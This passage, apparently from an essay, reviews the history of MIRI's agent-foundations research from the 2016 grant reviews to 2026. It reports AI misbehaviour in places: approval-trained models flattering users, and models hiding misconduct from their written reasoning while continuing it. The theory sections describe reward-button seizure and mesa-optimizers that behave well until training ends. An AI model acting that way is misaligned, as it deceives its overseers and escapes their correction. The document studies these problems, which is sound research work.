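| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | Best received of all |
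| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Both reviewers were critical |

He was right about Garrabrant's two papers but underestimated Fallenstein and Kumar's, which he thought most readers would not understand. He also wrote that he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. These were rough guesses, and only one external reviewer read Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so his error is weak evidence about his judgement in general.

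MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, poor reviews are weak evidence of poor research. But the reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper understood and admired a very specialised piece of work without any such discussion. One critic of MIRI was also worried that Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours. Soares took some of the blame, saying he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly and noticed the misunderstandings too late.

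### Dewey's argument in 2017

Open Philanthropy had published its conclusions about relevance without the detailed reasoning. In 2017 Dewey gave his own reasons in an essay on "highly reliable agent design", the core of MIRI's agenda, which aims at a complete description of ideal reasoning from first principles. Dewey had struggled to get a clear argument for it out of many conversations with MIRI, and settled on this version:

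1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to lead to catastrophe.
4. Developers should therefore begin by working out such a description.

Dewey agreed with much of this, including that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's kind of description would apply to the AI systems people would actually build. He knew of no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were close to what MIRI wanted but had not been useful in this way, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI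 had inspired them.

He also expected a very promising approach to have won over more AI researchers. He admitted that social barriers could explain a lack of support, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory even though he thought it was good philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely had vouched for it, and he had no comparable evidence for the rest of the agenda. Given these doubts, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place.

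Dewey lowered this to about 10% because he saw more promise in training a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Such a system could make a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a rough one would include that people do not want to be killed and that it should ask when it is unsure. If this approach had a deep flaw that only MIRI's research could fix, Dewey expected earlier and less dangerous systems to reveal it.

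He still favoured funding some of MIRI's research, since a 10% chance was worth something and few others would pay for the research. But he was ambivalent about helping MIRI expand it.

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the third step. He was concerned about early design choices that seem minor but make a system very hard to align later. He did not think every small bug would be catastrophic, or that an AI system had to be proven safe. He compared these choices to a decision about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security problems decades later. He thought the most likely failures were that a careful team would be unable to build advanced AI at all, or would see that its system was misaligned but fail to fix it in time. He also thought Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of precedent. Probability theory doesn't describe a complete AI system,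 but it helps engineers understand the ones they build, and he thought a theory of logical uncertainty might do the same.

Other readers questioned the comparison with learning from humans. One suggested that learning from humans looked better partly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano, who had developed much of the approach, replied that it was concrete enough to write as code and so easier to criticise. The reader also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and suggested using the forum to find people who knew MIRI's work better. Consulting them would have added expertise but made the review less independent, since several of the contributors the reader named were MIRI associates or later joined its staff.

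### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant was larger and came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned. At $1.25 million a year, it was a little less than the amount Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the money would cover about half of MIRI's expected budget, provided MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere.

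The main reason was a single, very positive review of logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

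Its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One well-informed enthusiast could be enough to justify a grant from a funder willing to take risks, though one favourable review does not outweigh the others as evidence about the research. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years and described the pros and cons of the grant in much the same way as before.

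### The forecasts in 2026

The advisors' forecast has held up well so far. Their 20 years will not be over until 2036, but the leading AI systems of 2026 were all built with deep learning, so the situation in which they expected MIRI's research to be least useful is much more likely than it seemed in 2016. No leading developer is known to have used the research to make one of these systems safer.

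Dewey was also right that training on human examples and feedback would matter more in practice, since the leading developers rely on it to shape how their models behave. But a model rewarded for people's approval can learn to flatter them or tell them what they want to hear, even when it isn't true.

There is also evidence against Dewey's more specific hope of training the reasoning itself. If developers penalise a model for mentioning misconduct in its written reasoning, it may stop mentioning the misconduct but keep engaging in it. A system can therefore learn to produce reasoning that people approve of without acting on it.

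As Dewey had expected, these problems appeared in earlier systems, where researchers could notice them. They also fit Soares's view that a system is hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons. They make Dewey's preferred approach look less reliable than he hoped. But nobody has shown that a theory of ideal reasoning would have prevented them, so they don't make MIRI's approach look more useful.

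## The Embedded Agency framing and agent foundations after 2018

Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted that the problems MIRI studied would matter for the AI systems people build. A year into Open Philanthropy's larger grant, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) gave a new rationale for studying these problems. It presented them as aspects of a single puzzle about how an agent can reason and act well when it is part of the world it is trying to change. MIRI published the work as a series, timed to coincide with the launch of the Alignment Forum in October 2018. A paper version followed in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all versions in 2020.

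The new framing did not settle whether the research would be useful. In 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team after growing pessimistic that researchers would solve alignment in time. Former MIRI researchers Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat have since joined Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026.

### An agent inside its world

In the paper version, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the puzzle with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is in much the same position. It considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains it.

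Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no screen or controller separating her from it. The world is too big for her to model completely in her head. She can alter herself, so she needs some way to know that the changes are improvements. She also consists of parts, which may come to work against her.

These difficulties correspond roughly to the four parts of *Embedded Agency*, though the authors stress that the parts overlap. Most of the forum's 2015 topics fit into the first three.

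| Part of *Embedded Agency* | Forum topics of 2015 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory | Largely carried over |
| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty, reflective world-models | Merged into one topic |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility | Grouped as problems of trusting a more capable successor |
| Subsystem alignment | None | New as a main topic, though Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had written about it in 2015 |

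Demski and Garrabrant called their list "largely a refactoring" of MIRI's earlier agenda. Their references include a forum post by each of them and the papers on reflective oracles and logical induction.

### The five-and-ten problem

The decision theory part begins with a problem that looks trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, including that it gets whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

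If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5.
2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not taken the $10, so the second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
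4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this as well.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, a statement that is true only because the agent turns it down. The agent will not learn of its mistake from experience, since it never takes the $10.

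Switching from proofs to probabilities does not reliably help. An agent that is certain it won't take an action has to divide by zero to work out what the action would lead to. An agent that is almost certain may get a bad answer. For example, an agent that turns right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and otherwise always turns left, will expect turning right to go badly because it associates turning right with being broken.

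Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. This gives it real experience, but only of acting unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy will not get the job.

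They did not expect a real AI system to leave $10 on the table for this reason. They argued that people handle the choice easily, but existing theories of rational choice cannot explain how, even when the agent knows everything about its situation.

A card game shows why an agent may also have to consider what it would have done if it had seen something else. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

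Under updateless decision theory, Alice should never show the card, because she would have committed to that before the draw. But the theory requires her earlier self to foresee every situation she might face, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

### Models, successors and subsystems

An ideal Bayesian predictor predicts nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses, even if none of them is true. But this guarantee covers only its predictions. If all its hypotheses are false, its probabilities may oscillate forever, and it may misjudge what causes what. The known guarantees that AIXI will act well all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later worked on this problem by developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world.

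The agent's model can also change what it is modelling. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of contradiction by randomising.

Robust delegation is about an agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one. The agent usually has only a rough measure of what it wants, and a measure that works well in ordinary cases can fail when a powerful system pushes it to an extreme. Taylor's quantilizers limit the damage if they draw from a trusted set of actions. Suppose the measure is off by one point on average across that set. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% will overestimate the value of its action by at most 10 points on average, and one that picks from the top 1% by at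 most 100. The overestimate reaches these limits when all the error is in the actions that look best. The method doesn't include a way to find the trusted set, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer.

A system that learns from a reward button has a reason to seize the button. One fix is to have it judge plans by its current standard for good outcomes, since seizing the button is usually a bad plan by that standard. But if the standard is to satisfy people's preferences, the system might give people a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

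Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within the agent. A system that builds houses might create, deliberately or by accident, a helper that cares only about stairs. Developers often search through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the program they find may itself pursue a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer and compare it to humans, whom evolution selected for reproducing but who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation could behave well until its training ended.

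Testing alone cannot rule this out. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and an unsafe one prints 1 for a while and then 0. An observer who only watches the output would have to wait longer than any unsafe program of the same length can run before printing 0. That time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

### Is there a theory to find?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple underlying theory. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in an equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as useful an idea. Nobody can write down a formula for the fitness of a particular animal, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and suspected that it lay behind much of the enthusiasm for agent foundations.

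Demski replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that the research didn't depend much on the answer. Biologists still needed the theory of evolution, although they could not calculate fitness exactly. But he shared his critics' pessimism about whether the research would be ready in time to affect real AI systems. He worked on it anyway, partly because he saw little hope for aligning AI without a better understanding.

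Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that the two sides were often discussing different arguments. They identified four:

- **Incidental utility:** the research helps people understand some safety problems. This is easy to defend but gives no reason to prefer it to other safety research.
- **Deconfusion:** researchers cannot align advanced AI while they are so confused about what agents are, even if clearing up the confusion never produces an exact theory.
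- **Precise specification:** an exact theory would let developers build at least one advanced system whose reasoning they understood.
- **Prediction:** an exact theory would let them predict roughly how any agent will behave, including one built by methods they do not understand.

MIRI's staff had mostly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had made the prediction argument, though some critics, possibly including Dewey, seemed to be answering it. Dewey observed that no complete description of ideal reasoning had yet helped anyone build an AI system, which counts mainly against the last two arguments.

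The deconfusion argument is harder to refute and harder to test because it doesn't commit the researchers to a finished theory. One critic, Rohin Shah, argued that an imprecise theory would be too many steps removed from real systems to help, because engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough to support the next. Demski replied that security experts can work without exact predictions of what attackers will do, as long as they have an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

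Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, raised a different concern, that the research might also help people build more capable AI sooner if it succeeded. Dai gave this as a reason for having stopped working on decision theory.

Philosophers have objected to functional decision theory, a successor to updateless decision theory developed at MIRI. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were also deciding what every accurate prediction of its choice will be. William MacAskill described a choice between two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but an almost infallible predictor put a bomb in it if it predicted the agent would take the right-hand one. The agent knows the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, since agents who follow this policy almost never face a bomb. MacAskill considered it plainly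 irrational to choose certain death to save $100. Critics have also complained that the theory doesn't explain how to work out what would happen if a fixed program gave a different answer. *Embedded Agency* lists the same question as an open problem.

### The dispute over experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) tried to explain why researchers in the field seldom run experiments. Altair wants to understand something in the real world, as a scientist does, but works almost entirely by proving theorems. The powerful agents the field studies do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair compared the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a modern computer.

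An anonymous critic wrote a reply longer than the original post, arguing that experiments show whether mathematics describes anything real and that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use. In the critic's view, people remember Turing and Einstein because they were exceptions. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and argued that if a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI.

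Altair replied that a theory would eventually have to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after more than three years there was still no theory to test. This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference to evidence, but it also means that outsiders have little evidence by which to judge whether the work is succeeding.

Cole Wyeth offered one modest example of a successful prediction. Wyeth had expected language models to approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well from examples in their prompts, without further training, and they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection with agent foundations very loose. In the same discussion, Ngo said his position had changed "dramatically" since 2018 and was now close to the realism he had once criticised.

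### MIRI parts with the team

Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus before the forum closed. MIRI says it focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013, then on a new, more engineering-heavy set of projects from 2017 to 2020. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research of any kind. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built smarter-than-human AI. It also thought governments had become more likely to act, because ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger.

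In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised support for various research programs, but by early July it no longer had an agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process behind this change had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he had not yet found new funding.

MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. Some readers asked why MIRI, which wanted governments to halt AI development, would drop research that could make use of the extra time. A member of MIRI's staff answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations. MIRI had done more than any other organisation to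 promote this research, and it parted with the team partly because it doubted the research would succeed and partly because time was short.

### The work in 2025 and 2026

Former members of the team mostly had to look for funding individually. An attempt to set up a new organisation for several of them raised relatively little money. Other groups, including Altair's Dovetail, were already working on similar questions. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) describes Dovetail as using foundational mathematics to understand the nature of AI agents.

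A larger employer appeared in June 2026, when researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, founded a nonprofit named Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would become Resolution, because a friend's startup was already using the name Sequent. Resolution supports a range of theoretical and experimental projects, any of which may fail, and is investing heavily in automating the research.

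In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen named the team's first five members: himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue "in the spirit of" MIRI's team, and Gillen recommended *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of most of their motives. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

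Gillen acknowledges that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence more important than technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's advisors made a similar point about short timelines ten years earlier. Gillen hopes AI tools will speed up the work but does not know how much they will help.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from the funder that, under its earlier name, reviewed MIRI in 2016. The grant supports all of Resolution, so it is weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving now thinks of agent foundations.

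### Influence on the large laboratories

The clearest sign of influence at a large AI company is the work of Meulemans and colleagues, the Google team that used reflective oracles. They cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment. In the Google team's theory, an agent considers "universes" that contain itself and everything else, and gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents, because a single description covers much of both. The agent therefore tends to expect similar agents to act as it does.

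Meulemans and colleagues were mainly interested in how AI systems might learn to cooperate and negotiate. Their results are about idealised agents, though they think these resemble current AI agents built on models that predict both actions and observations.

*Embedded Agency* had introduced its subject through the shortcomings of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter invented. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter examined the common claims that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. They tried to state these failures exactly and prove that they occur, mainly in a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper engages directly with the problem, though both researchers already specialised in AIXI.

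In other cases, the only evidence of influence is a similarity of subject. AI companies now study whether a model might behave well during training and differently afterwards, which is close to the central worry of subsystem alignment. But Demski and Garrabrant took the idea of such a "treacherous turn" from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so these companies may not have learned of the problem from MIRI.
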